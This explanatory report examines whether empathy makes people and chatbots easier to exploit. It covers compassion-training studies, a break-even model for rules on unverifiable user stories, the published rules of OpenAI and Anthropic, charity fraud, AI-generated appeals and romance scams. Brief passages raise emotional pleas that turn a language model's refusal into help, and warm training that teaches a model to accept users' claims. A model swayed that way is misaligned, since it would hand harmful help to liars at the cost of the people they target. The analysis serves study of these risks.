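*A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* describes an experiment in which Klimecki and colleagues gave 25 young women a six-hour course in empathy and later a six-hour course in compassion, and encouraged them to practise at home. Another 28 took two matching courses in memory skills. After the empathy course, the first group felt more empathy and more negative emotion when watching videos of other people. After the compassion course, they felt more positive emotion, and the increase in negative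 emotion shrank. Brain scans also showed more activity in different regions after each course, including the anterior insula after empathy training and the ventral striatum after compassion training.

The researchers did not randomly assign the women to groups, and everyone in the first group took the empathy course first. Women who practised more did not change more, which is a little surprising if the practice caused the change.

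Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011), in *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, measured helping directly, rather than how people felt while watching a video. Players had limited time to guide a character through a maze to a treasure worth half a Swiss franc. According to *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior*, they could also open gates for another player who was after a different treasure, although they had been told to earn as much as possible. Helping increased among people who had taken a short compassion course but not among those who had taken a memory course. Practice did seem to matter here, since people who had practised more helped more when the other player could not return the favour.

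Another experiment, in *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, compared two weeks of compassion training with training in reappraisal, which teaches people to reinterpret upsetting events. Participants watched one player treat another unfairly and could then spend their own money to help the victim. The compassion group spent $1.14 on average and the reappraisal group $0.61. In a separate game, the two groups did not differ in how much they punished unfair players.

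These studies support half of the third view, that people can learn to care more without becoming more distressed. They didn't test whether people who care more can still check a story, because no participant had to decide whether one was true. A donor who gives nearly twice as much would presumably also be more profitable for a swindler. Compassion training doesn't seem to make people better at working out what others think, either. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* reports a randomised trial in which training delivered by an app produced small gains in compassion for other people but no change in a test of this skill.

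### How many liars a generous rule can bear

The people who set a chatbot's rules can't check each user's story, but they can work out what would happen if everyone who told the same story got the same answer.

Suppose a share *q* of the people who tell a story are lying. Helping an honest person does an amount of good *b*, and helping a liar does an amount of harm *h*, both compared with refusing. Helping everyone is worthwhile only if

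(1 − *q*)*b* > *qh*

Collecting the terms in *q* gives *b* > *q*(*b* + *h*), so the break-even share of liars is

*b* / (*b* + *h*)

Imagine two cases, in each of which 100 people write to a chatbot and 20 of them are lying. In the first, they want help with a letter asking a landlord for more time to pay because of a death in the family. In the second, they want the address of a sister who has cut off contact, because their mother is dying, and the liars are violent former partners of the woman they want to find. Suppose helping an honest person is worth 1 unit in both cases. This value and those for the harms are invented.

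| | Letter to a landlord (*h* = 2) | Hidden address (*h* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by helping 80 honest people | 80 | 80 |
| Harm done by helping 20 liars | 40 | 2,000 |
| Net result of helping everyone | +40 | −1,920 |
| Break-even share of liars | 33% | about 1% |

With the address, even one liar among the 100 is too many, because the 100 units of harm slightly outweigh the 99 units of good. So a rule-setter could believe that most of these people are telling the truth, feel sorry for them, and still be right to refuse them all.

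The formula has no term for how much the helper cares. If the helper cares twice as much about everyone affected, *b* and *h* both double and the break-even share does not change. If the helper cares twice as much about the person asking and no more about anyone else, only *b* doubles, and the break-even share for the landlord's letter rises from a third to a half. On this account, an agent is easier to exploit when it cares more about the person asking than about the others affected.

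The share of liars also depends on the rule. If people learn that a story about a death in the family always works, more of them will tell it. Suppose the 80 honest letter-writers stay the same while the liars increase from 20 to 60. The good is still 80 units but the harm is now 120, so the rule's net gain of 40 units becomes a net loss of 40. The rule does more harm than good once there are more than 40 liars. Anyone who estimates *q* from the people who asked before the rule existed will make the rule too generous.

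An easy check can make such a rule worthwhile. If the check catches 80 per cent of the 60 liars and wrongly turns away 5 per cent of the honest people, 76 honest people and 12 liars get the letter. The net benefit is 52 units before subtracting the burden of checking, and the prospect of a check may deter some liars. The same check would be far too weak for the address, because 4 of the original 20 liars would get through and do 400 units of harm.

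When no check is good enough, people can sometimes offer help that is of little use to a liar. Someone who wants to tell a sister about their dying mother could send a letter through an organisation that forwards it without revealing where she lives. A reader of Riley's blog who had insisted on paying the hospital directly would have learned that there was no bill.

Asking the user a question takes even less effort, but it works as a check only if honest people can answer more easily than liars, which isn't true of "Are you really her brother?"

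### Developers' rules on stories they cannot verify

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to decide whether to refuse by asking users what they intend. For the most dangerous material, the user's reasons make no difference. A model should not give anyone a precise recipe for methamphetamine, and a user's claim that thousands of people will die unless the model complies should not change how it reads its higher-ranking rules.

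An example about politics uses similar reasoning to the break-even calculation. A father of two young daughters, leaning towards one candidate, asks the model to change his mind. The model may give him general arguments for the other side but not persuasion tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get such material by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI accepts more risk when the potential harm is smaller. Someone who claims to run a shop can get a list of common shoplifting methods, without detailed instructions, even though OpenAI recognizes that a thief might use it.

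A user's circumstances can also count against a request. The model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who just asks, but not for someone who wants to build one. If a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope, the model should take their distress seriously by responding to the risk of suicide instead of naming a shop.

OpenAI has since updated the document twice. The August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The current edition, dated 29 October 2026, is now organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the red lines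 unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. A user's plea therefore still ranks below the fixed rules. The new edition also lists manipulation by third parties as one of its main categories of risk.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts more weight on character. According to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should be exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful and caring about the world. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* lists the handling of claims of authority among the specific questions the constitution raises. A model that relies on judgement can respond to details that the writers of a rule didn't foresee, but a competent liar can supply those details. For requests like the hidden address, where one liar in a hundred is too many, a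 fixed rule is probably better, even though it will fail some honest people.

### When feeling gets in the way of checking

The most serious problem for the third view is that someone who is moved by a story may be unable to do the calculation. Strong feeling may take up the attention needed to check the story, and psychologists have studied whether emotional arousal makes people worse at judging fraudulent offers. Demanding proof from someone who says she has cancer is also unkind if she is ill, and the people who feel most for her will find it hardest to do. Riley probably benefited from that reluctance.

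If people check less as their concern grows, they catch a smaller share of liars. Caring and giving in would still be different things, but making people more caring would make them easier to exploit, as the first view predicts. Singer and Klimecki distinguish compassion from distress, and perhaps it is distress that interferes with checking. Compassion without distress would then leave people able to think. But if people fail to check because they don't want to hurt someone they care about, compassion training could make the problem worse.

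Something similar could happen to a language model. If the sample conversations that teach it a caring tone also mostly show the assistant accepting whatever the user says, it may learn both habits together.

One remedy is to decide how to check a story before hearing it. A charity can ask every applicant for a doctor's letter without accusing any of them of lying, and a developer can leave the final decision to a separate program that doesn't receive the plea. This does little for someone who reads an appeal on a blog alone and can send money immediately.

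### Questions that divide the three views

Evidence on the following questions would help to decide between the views.

1. Do people give more to a single victim, and is that how sham charities make their money? The weakness view predicts that the most moving appeals do the most damage. The third view predicts that the money is lost wherever nobody checks.
2. Does an attachment built up over months stop the victims of romance scams from checking, or do they check and get false answers?
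3. When a caller fakes a family emergency, would one phone call to the relative end the fraud, and can frightened people bring themselves to make it?
4. Do people with more empathy lose money to fraud more often? If they don't, the weakness view is in trouble, at least as an account of fraud.
5. Does sympathy for a victim make people willing to harm others even when the story is true? Checking the facts would not prevent that.
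6. How often do emotional appeals turn a language model's refusal into help, and do they work better than appeals that involve no emotion?
7. Does training a model to be warm make it easier to exploit? The safeguard view predicts that a model which really gave weight to other people's welfare would refuse more of the requests that would hurt them.
8. Can clinicians refuse drugs to patients they feel for, day after day, without ceasing to feel for them?

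## Charity appeals and charity fraud: the pull of a single victim

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the death of a particular person arouses anxiety, guilt and awe, but that "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death". Psychologists later tested this idea in experiments on giving, and many charities concluded from the results that they should tell one person's story. A swindler could draw the same lesson. If people do give more to a single victim, an appeal showing a crying child, like "Daniel" in the Facebook advertisements, should raise more money than an appeal describing a famine.

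### Experiments on one victim and many

In 2003, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein tested the idea by letting participants give money to someone they knew only by a number, which they drew from a bag. Those who drew the number before deciding gave more than those who decided first, although the number told them nothing about the person.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, used something closer to a real charity appeal. Some people read about Rokia, a starving girl in Mali, and others read statistics about hunger among millions. People gave much more to Rokia. Donors who were taught about this discrepancy before being asked for money gave less to Rokia and no more to the statistical victims. This result is awkward for anyone who hopes, as Paul Bloom does, that reasoning will direct compassion to where it does the most good.

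Rokia was both a single victim and an identified one. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov had tested the effects of these two factors separately in 2005. They told about 120 students at the Hebrew University that either one sick child or eight needed an expensive treatment, with the same total cost in both cases. Some of the students also got the children's names, ages and pictures. These students offered more for one child than for eight, while the number of children made no difference to the others. Kogut and Ritov then repeated the comparison with real money, and one identified child again received far more than the group, even though the group included some of the same children.

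### Psychic numbing

The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term psychic numbing for the way feeling weakens as the number of victims grows. In its milder form, each additional victim adds less feeling than the one before. Suppose people value saving *n* lives at √*n*. Saving one woman is worth 1 unit if nobody else is in danger. If rescuers are already saving 87 other people, saving her as well raises the total value from √87 to √88, an increase of about 0.05 units. Saving her now seems worth about a twentieth as much, although she is in just as much danger.

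On this curve the total still rises with each additional life. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues argued that it sometimes falls, and that this can begin with the second victim. They asked Swedish students to donate to Rokia, to a boy called Moussa, or to both together. In one experiment the students only said what they would give. In another they had just earned 70 crowns and could put some of the coins in an envelope to donate. The table shows the average gifts in crowns.

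| | One child | Two children together | Per child, when there were two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical gift | 37.7 | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Real gift | 24.5 | 21.5 | 10.8 |

The difference is large with hypothetical money but shrinks to three crowns with real money. That smaller difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction.

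Students who saw one child also felt better about donating, and Västfjäll and colleagues concluded that this good feeling led to the larger gifts. In the real-money experiment, however, the students rated their feelings after deciding what to give, so their generosity may have put them in a better mood. Instead of relying on ratings, a further experiment recorded activity in the cheek muscles that people use to smile. Both smiling and gifts declined as the number of children rose, though the average gift fell only from 24.9 crowns for one child to 23.4 for two.

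### The effect in larger experiments

Later experiments with many more participants have mostly failed to find that people give more to a single victim. One reason may be that the appeals in the Rokia experiment differed in more than the number of victims. Rokia's had a photograph, told a story about a child and explained how the money would help her. The statistical appeal was a list of bullet points with no photograph, covered adults as well as children, and didn't explain what a donation would do.

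*The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) removed these differences. In one experiment, 1,085 Americans read an appeal about either Rokia or girls across Kenya. The wording was otherwise identical, and the appeal came with a child's photograph, a map or no picture. Participants then said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate. They offered $7.89 on average, and neither the number of girls nor the picture made a significant difference. The number of victims didn't matter in another experiment either, where 924 people read about one struggling mother, five, millions, or millions with one as an example. Participants were promising money they might never win, which could have made a difference harder to detect. Hart and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments might have missed a very small effect.

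Maier, Wong and Feldman tried to replicate the 2007 experiment and failed, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. They estimated that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in donations, with an upper margin of error of 0.3 per cent.

In 2019 other researchers repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 2,003 Americans and analyzed 1,835 of them after planned exclusions. Participants said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. The average was about $3 for both one child and eight, with or without names and faces. Many people offered the full $5, which may have hidden some differences. But the experiment did detect another bias, since people offered less for children with Russian names and nationality than for those with American ones.

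Before most of these failures, Lee and Feeley had pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a single victim and helping. The largest experiment, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of 0.004. Averages like this tend to be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that show no effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same experiments, corrected for this bias, and got 0.002. They calculated that the results were about 15 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one.

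These correlations can be converted into money. When two groups are the same size, a correlation of *r* means that their averages differ by about 2*r* standard deviations. In Hart and colleagues' experiment on mothers, the average offer was $12.83 and the standard deviation was $13.94. A correlation of 0.05 would therefore mean a difference of about $1.39 per person, which would be worthwhile for a charity, while a correlation of 0.002 would mean a difference of about 6 cents.

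Västfjäll himself has since published results that go against the effect. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five experiments with 7,996 people in all, which found that identifying a victim strengthened people's feelings but didn't increase the amount they offered. In one experiment, people imagined that a kindergarten was collecting money for Christmas presents for 20 poor children. They offered $64.20 on average if they saw a photograph of one of the girls and $72.64 if they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. In another, a letter from parents to their child with cancer aroused stronger feelings than a description of a hospital's work but led to smaller offers.

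A change in how the researchers asked did raise the offers. Some people had to say what they would give to one child before saying what they would give to all 20, and they offered $89.92 for the group. People who answered only about the group offered $47.09. All this money was hypothetical, but Hart and colleagues mention a test on real mailings, in which Lesner and Rasmussen found that letters about an identifiable victim did no better than letters with statistics. (Researchers have looked for the effect in language models too.)

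Bloom's complaint that people ignore numbers still stands. In the 2019 experiment, people offered about the same whether $500,000 would save one child or all eight. Someone who cared equally about every child would surely have offered more for the eight. The newer evidence instead undermines the narrower claim, more relevant to fraud, that a single victim has a special pull.

### Famous photographs

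News of a single victim can prompt many people to give. In September 2015, newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian refugee who had drowned as his family tried to reach Europe. The Migrant Offshore Aid Station, a charity that rescues people at sea, recorded a 15-fold increase in donations within 24 hours. In 1987, Americans gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to the family of Jessica McClure, a toddler whom rescuers took 58 hours to free from a well in Texas.

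These cases show that one child can be at the centre of a surge in donations, but they don't show how much of the surge was due to the child. Kurdi's photograph came with intense news coverage, from which people also learned how bad the crisis was and who was trying to help. The cases are also unrepresentative, because charities and newspapers publish pictures of suffering children all the time and people remember the few that changed something. An experiment measures the average effect of a picture, which could be close to zero even if one picture in a thousand has an enormous effect.

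A charity that prints one leaflet can't count on having a picture that draws donations. A swindler who advertises online can try dozens of stories, see within days which bring in money, and spend the rest of the budget on those.

### How the child cancer campaigns worked

In October 2023 Simi Jolaoso, a BBC reporter, noticed a YouTube advertisement for a campaign that appeared to have raised more than half a million dollars for a young girl. Jolaoso's team found more such videos, with children from different countries but very similar pictures and wording. The BBC published its investigation in December 2025. According to Podcasting Today's *BBC World Service podcast investigates child cancer charity scam*, the reporters used facial recognition, location clues and social media to identify 15 families whose children appeared in the videos. Nine of the families seemed to have dealt with the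 same network. The Bangladeshi news agency UNB reported that those nine told the BBC they had received none of the roughly $4 million the campaigns had apparently raised.

The children were ill, but the film-makers staged much of what viewers saw. Families described being asked to shave their children's heads and attach fake medical equipment. The children had to cry and plead for help, and someone reportedly put onions under one boy's eyes. Parents said they agreed because the videos were supposed to pay for better treatment. In the Philippines, Aljin Tabasa, whose seven-year-old son Khalil had cancer, received a $700 filming fee, while the campaign appeared to raise $27,000. Khalil died a year after the filming.

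Many of the campaigns had links to an organisation called Chance Letikva, which is also listed as the manager of the Facebook page for "Daniel". The Kyiv Independent investigated that overlapping network and described how children came to be in the films. A woman who called herself Taya approached parents in Ukrainian hospitals, and some doctors told parents to contact her. She had the parents fill in a form about the child's illness and take a few photographs, which she sent to "sponsors" abroad. The selected children travelled to a clinic in Chernivtsi that was not treating them. They spent a few hours there over two days, moving between rooms and changing clothes so that they would look like patients.

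Parents received $1,200 to $1,700 in cash. Under the agreement Taya offered them, they would get $6,000 to $10,000 in all, depending on how well the advertising did, but the campaign's fundraising target was not included. The fee was only 1 or 2 per cent of an average campaign's total. Daneil's mother signed without reading the agreement, because her son was ill and they needed money in any case.

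The campaigns also changed the children's names. Maksym became Alex, Serhii became Andrew and Ivan became David. This fits the finding that Americans offer less for children with Russian names. Whoever chose the new names may have noticed the same pattern in the donations.

The BBC named an Israeli man living in Canada as a key figure. Neither he nor Chance Letikva responded to its findings. The fullest denial came from the Hope for Life representative who had told The Kyiv Independent that most of the money went on advertising. He said the organisation did "everything by the book" and never altered a diagnosis, but the reporters confirmed at least four such changes. He also said parents had asked for the name changes, which the mothers denied. Taya said she had worked unpaid to help sick children and could not say where the money went.

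### Whether fraud needs the effect

A campaign like this can be very profitable even if the typical viewer isn't moved. The donations displayed on the page for "Daniel" averaged about €35. If three-quarters of that went on advertising, as the Hope for Life representative's figures suggest, the campaign spent about €26 to find each donor. If a thousand views of an advertisement cost €10, a price chosen only for illustration, €26 buys 2,600 views, and the campaign needs only one viewer in 2,600 to give. An experiment that compares the average gifts of a few hundred people is too small to detect such a rare response.

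So pictures of crying children may still be useful to swindlers despite the failed replications. The failures suggest that swindlers don't need people in general to be especially moved by a single victim, since a few very responsive people are enough.

Judging by their public claims, some charity frauds have raised money without focusing on a single victim. In May 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and authorities from every state charged four cancer charities and their operators with taking more than $187 million from donors. About $5 million of that, or 2.7 per cent, went to charitable purposes, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. Most of the rest went to fundraisers and the operators, their families and their friends.

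Two fundraising claims in the FTC's *Sham Cancer Charities* (2015) are general and mention no particular patient. The Breast Cancer Society described itself as one of the few national charities giving patients direct help and financial aid. Children's Cancer Fund of America thanked donors for helping "these children" with hospice equipment, medical supplies and medication. The fundraisers may have told more personal stories in their calls and letters, but the general statements were evidently good enough to print. Two of the charities later agreed to dissolve in a settlement that also banned their president, according to Truth in Advertising's *FTC*.

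This case is hard to reconcile with the idea that the most moving appeals are the most dangerous. Its size doesn't show that dull appeals do more damage, though, because the four charities were much bigger operations. Donors to the four charities and donors to "Daniel" had all felt some sympathy for people with cancer, which most people feel, and none of them could see what happened to their money. Someone who pays for a chair will notice if it doesn't arrive, but a donor who pays for a child's medicine never expects to see it, so the donor's experience is the same if the charity keeps the money.

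This favours the view that caring and being exploited are separate, since the swindlers relied on the lack of a check. It also shows that a useful check would have to be demanding. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, advises donors not to give under pressure and to check that a charity is properly registered, but Chance Letikva was registered in both Israel and the United States. Even when a charity and its patients are real, the money may not reach them. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli court orders officials to repay millions over diverted cancer donation* reports that seven charity officials must repay 1.85 million shekels because money for children with cancer had gone to another cause.

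Donors can check an appeal better by asking what share of the money reaches patients and whether anyone outside the charity can confirm it. The head of Tabletochki, a Ukrainian foundation for children with cancer that publishes its accounts, told The Kyiv Independent that 10 to 25 per cent is an acceptable share to spend on fundraising. An honest answer about how much reached patients would have exposed both the four American charities and the Ukrainian campaigns, if donors could have got one.

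### Generated suffering

The Ukrainian campaigns had a serious weakness because they used real children. Reporters could search for the children's faces, find their mothers and ask how much money they had received. Reporters couldn't trace a family this way if the child were AI-generated.

In July 2026 ABC News Verify, a fact-checking team at Australia's public broadcaster, reported on the Lily Jay Foundation, a charity set up by the influencer Lily Jay Hinson. The New Daily (2026) describes one video in which a blonde woman stands among smiling children with lollipops and announces that a new orphanage has opened in Africa. The woman, the children and the foundation's banner all appear to be AI-generated. Other recent videos seemed to show people handing out food in Uganda, Nepal and Sudan. The foundation has admitted using AI-generated content, according to The Nightly's *Humanitarian foundation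 set up by Aussie influencer Lily Jay Hinson*. The admission doesn't prove that the foundation delivered no aid, but donors can't treat the video as evidence that the orphanage exists.

AI-generated scenes of suffering can also benefit people who never ask for donations. Lead Stories' *Don't Let Fake Father-Daughter Hospital Scenes Put Your Judgment In A Coma* (2026) describes videos in which a father cries beside his unconscious daughter and asks only for prayers. Many of the videos were AI-generated. A viewer who types a prayer loses no money, but comments help a video reach more people. Atkinson's *Dying boy's photos exploited to trick Australian social media users* (2026) reports on a similar scheme that used real photographs. Facebook pages drew readers to websites full of advertisements by inventing stories about Australian sports stars visiting a boy with cancer. The boy was an American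 who had died in 2025.

Established aid organisations have started using such pictures too. Briefly's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money* summarises reporting by The Guardian on generated scenes of thin children in muddy water and refugees holding tin bowls. One advantage of generated pictures is that no real child has to have their head shaved or onions put under their eyes. But a charity that does real work gives up its main advantage over a sham one when it illustrates that work with people who don't exist.

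### The cost to honest appeals

In December 2025 a storm flooded tents in Gaza, and AI-generated videos of children in the rain spread alongside credible reports of the flooding. *AI Videos Of Flooded Tents In Gaza Are NOT Real* (Malashenko, 2025) identified some of the fakes by their oddly shaped hands and distorted faces. An Israeli news outlet then presented the fakes as a coordinated pro-Palestinian campaign. The fact-checking site Misbar (2025) reported that none of the accounts that first posted them was Palestinian, and argued that the videos helped people deny real suffering.

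People who saw a photograph of Sahar AlAjrami, a mother in Gaza, with two of her children decided that it was AI-generated, partly because of the strange wording on a pair of sandals. The sandals were real, and a shop in Libya had advertised the same ones in 2022. Gizmodo confirmed that AlAjrami was real by talking to her over video, which few people who see a photograph online will do.

Honest appeals also give fraudsters material to use. In Thessaloniki, parents of sick children have accused a nonprofit of raising money with photographs and details that the parents had made public, according to enikos.gr's *Απάτη με ΜΚΟ στη Θεσσαλονίκη* (2026). One parent said the organisation had collected €42,000 for their child and handed over nothing, according to iefimerida.gr's *Μάζεψαν 42.000 ευρώ για το παιδί μου και δεν πήρα τίποτα* (2026). Donors who gave that money may well think they have already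 helped the family.

Other thieves go after the families directly. *Scammers drain medical lifelines of desperate families seeking financial aid online* (Balbedina, 2026) describes a man in the Philippines who posted an appeal with his phone number at about two in the morning. Within ten minutes strangers were calling to offer help from government agencies and senators' offices, and he had more than 20 such calls over the next 12 hours. Rowel Sotis, caring for his mother after surgery, believed a caller who promised him 10,000 pesos. He opened a link that let the caller see his phone's screen, and lost about 3,000 pesos, enough for a month of his mother's medicine. He said he had been very stressed and had hardly slept. Elvirita Cruz, a kidney patient raising money for a transplant, lost about 30,000 pesos in a similar way.

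Sotis and Cruz lost money because their appeals showed that they were desperate, had an account to receive money, and expected strangers to contact them, not because they felt sorry for anyone. Honest families are therefore put at risk when donors demand more proof, the obvious remedy for charity fraud, because the families have to publish more photographs, medical documents and contact details, all of which a thief can use. It would be safer for a hospital to confirm privately to a crowdfunding site that the patient exists, and for the site to pay the hospital.

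## Romance scams and pig-butchering: exploiting attachment over months

A donor who sees an advertisement for "Daniel" can give within minutes and never think of him again, but victims of romance scams have usually exchanged messages with the swindler every day for weeks or months before they send any money. During that time they may fall in love, so the fraud can work even though they have plenty of time to check the story.

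In *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, the psychologist Monica Whitty (2013) worked out how these frauds unfold by interviewing 20 people, typically for three to five hours each. All but one lived in Britain. Sixteen had each lost between £300 and £240,000. The other four had sent nothing but felt like victims too, because they had believed in the relationship.

### From the profile to the next crisis

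Whitty's interviewees had all hoped to find an ideal partner, and the scammer's profile seemed to offer one. The invented men were often widowers with a child and a good career, and some of the women thought they were writing to an American soldier in Iraq. The invented women tended to be poor students or nurses. These profiles appeal mainly to the hope of love, though a widower or a struggling student also evokes pity.

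The swindler then builds intimacy. He claims to live abroad, which explains why the couple can't meet, and writes every morning and evening. Pam, one of the interviewees, said her supposed boyfriend wanted to know about her first nightmares as a child. Victims told these strangers things they had never told a previous partner, and reread the replies for comfort. Judy, who chatted for two hours every night, felt "completely addicted" and worried whenever an email was late. As the victim becomes attached, the swindler learns what will move them later.

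The first request is often for a gift or a small sum, which shows the swindler whether the victim will pay at all. People who have agreed to something small are also more likely to agree to something larger, partly because they want to behave consistently. In a couple of cases the swindler gave first. Ann received a huge box of flowers with chocolates and a teddy bear, which made her feel grateful and also seemed to show that the man was genuine. Even a doubtful friend admitted that he must be. Ann then started sending money.

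The scammer then invents a crisis, such as a car accident on the way to the airport, a mugging or a sick child. Empathic concern matters most at this stage, and the urgency leaves little time to think. Guilt and fear of losing the relationship add to the pressure. When a man called Mark began asking questions, the scammer accused him by email of not caring, and Mark broke off contact. Pam's "boyfriend" ended the relationship when she hesitated, and she sent the money once they were back together.

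Once a victim pays, the scammer presents another crisis or makes a series of small requests that can go on for years. The scammer may respond to a refusal by asking for less, which seems reasonable by comparison. One scammer asked a victim named Fred for about £2,000 for an air fare, and he sent half. As the payments mount up, victims also begin to hope for financial gain. Several women agreed to look after a soldier's luggage and then heard that customs officers had found money and gold in it, which the women could claim after paying various fees. Some flew to Ghana to sign for it. Armed men held them in an isolated room for a couple of days, showed them some of the money and let them go. The women carried on paying after they got home. One woman, Jane, kept paying partly because she had grown fond of "Jim", the invented diplomat in charge of the bags.

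The stages do not always come in this order. A woman whom Whitty calls Fiona spent about a month getting to know a man online who told her how kind and caring she was. He asked what she wanted to do with her life, and she said she wanted to live in France. He asked how much money she had, and she told him. He then said that he would like to marry her and would put in the same amount so they could live there together. Fiona was "walking on air". He had never asked her for anything until one day she logged on to find a long plea for help. Over a single weekend she sent him more than £90,000.

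After a month of planning, his emergency threatened Fiona's future as well as his, so she had reason to pay out of both concern for him and hope for herself. Pity alone can't explain the payment, since hardly anyone would send £90,000 to a stranger with the same emergency.

Whitty's interviewees were looking back on events they now understood differently, and 20 interviews can't show how often each tactic works. The interviews do suggest that knowing about this kind of fraud is poor protection. One man broke off with a swindler after two weeks, as soon as a business trip to Nigeria led to a request for money. During the interview, he turned out to be in touch with another swindler as well, who had waited more than a year before asking for money, and he believed that relationship was real.

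### A favour instead of a plea

The name pig-butchering compares the victim to a pig fattened before slaughter. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) call the fraud romance-baiting because they find the usual name dehumanising. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in these operations.

Pig-butchering often starts with a text message apparently meant for someone else, or with a match on a dating site. Weeks of friendly or romantic conversation follow, as in an ordinary romance scam, but the new friend appears to be rich and to need nothing. One trafficking survivor had posed as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, made occasional small investments and longed for love. The survivor's bosses chose that industry because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it, and because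 a woman with her own income wouldn't seem to be after their money.

The friend eventually mentions how well her investments are doing and offers to show the victim how to trade cryptocurrency on a website that the swindlers control. The victim puts in a little, sees a profit and can often withdraw some of it. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the swindlers then show bigger fake profits and may offer loans so that the victim can invest more. When the victim tries to take the money out, the swindlers demand taxes and fees, and finally disappear.

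Trust and hope of gain matter much more in this fraud than sympathy. Someone who sends money for a soldier's hospital bill is making a sacrifice for him, but to a victim of pig-butchering, the payment looks like a transfer between their own accounts. The hope is not always simple greed. Asyalı et al. (2026) argue in *Fake it till you make it* that the swindlers exploit people's wish to improve themselves, and the supposed friend does often behave like a patient teacher. The early withdrawal is especially effective because a sceptical victim will take it as a successful test.

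Romance scams and pig-butchering overlap. Most of the victims Whitty studied expected to get their money back, and the FTC (2026) now describes romance scammers as people who build a relationship with someone and then offer to help them invest.

### What victims report losing

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime. The averages in the table are the losses reported to IC3 in 2025 divided by the number of complaints.

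| Type of fraud | Complaints | Reported losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Investment involving cryptocurrency (included above) | 61,559 | $7.23 billion | $117,400 |
| Romance and confidence | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Charity | 662 | $7.9 million | $11,900 |

Losses in the romance scam category, which also includes fake family emergencies, rose by 38 per cent from 2024. People aged 60 or over suffered nearly two-thirds of these losses.

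The FTC recorded $7.9 billion in investment-scam losses for 2025, according to its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Its consumer page puts romance-scam losses at "$1.48 million", up 22 per cent. "Million" must be a slip for "billion", because these losses had already passed $1.16 billion by the end of September, according to Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion*. The FTC and FBI totals can't be added because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI.

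The FTC also gives a loss of $2,020 "per person", presumably the median. Dividing the nine-month total by the number of complaints gives an average of about $21,000. Most victims therefore lose a fairly modest amount, while a few lose at least as much as Fiona did.

Actual losses are much higher than reported ones. An FTC economist found that only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Adjusting for underreporting, the agency estimates that all fraud may have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the reported amount. Shame probably keeps some victims from reporting, particularly those whom scammers persuaded to undress on camera and then blackmailed. Others still believe the relationship is real, so they see nothing to report.

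The table shows that people lose about a thousand times more to investment fraud, such as a tip from a supposedly rich friend, than to charity fraud, which suggests that pity is not their main weakness. Part of the gap exists because donors to a sham charity may never discover the fraud. But the difference in average losses makes sense, because people limit what they give to strangers and may put everything they own into an investment.

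### The people who send the messages

The affectionate messages may come from someone who is also a victim. Crime syndicates traffic thousands of people into guarded compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia, and force them to work there. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Of the 145 insiders they interviewed, 115 had held low-level jobs, and most of those were trafficking survivors. They described quotas, violence for those who missed them, and inflated charges that kept them in debt. One said the bosses had billed him for "breathing seaside air".

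The researchers mapped one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff. Eighty-seven per cent of them made the first contact and built trust, then had to hand the conversation to senior staff, who took the money. These low-level workers did not need much cognitive empathy, or insight into people, because their bosses gave them scripts to copy and trained them to provide "emotional value".

A scammer's empathy can protect the victim only if he is free to act on it. A worker forced to run the scam may feel terrible for the woman he is writing to and keep writing because a guard will beat him if he stops.

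Governments have begun to close scam compounds and seize money. In August 2026 Cambodia said it no longer had any compounds, according to the Associated Press' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). In September American authorities acted against Xinbi Guarantee, an online marketplace for scammers, and restrained $52 million in one day, according to the US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026). That is under 1 per cent of what Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and restraining money is only a first step towards returning it.

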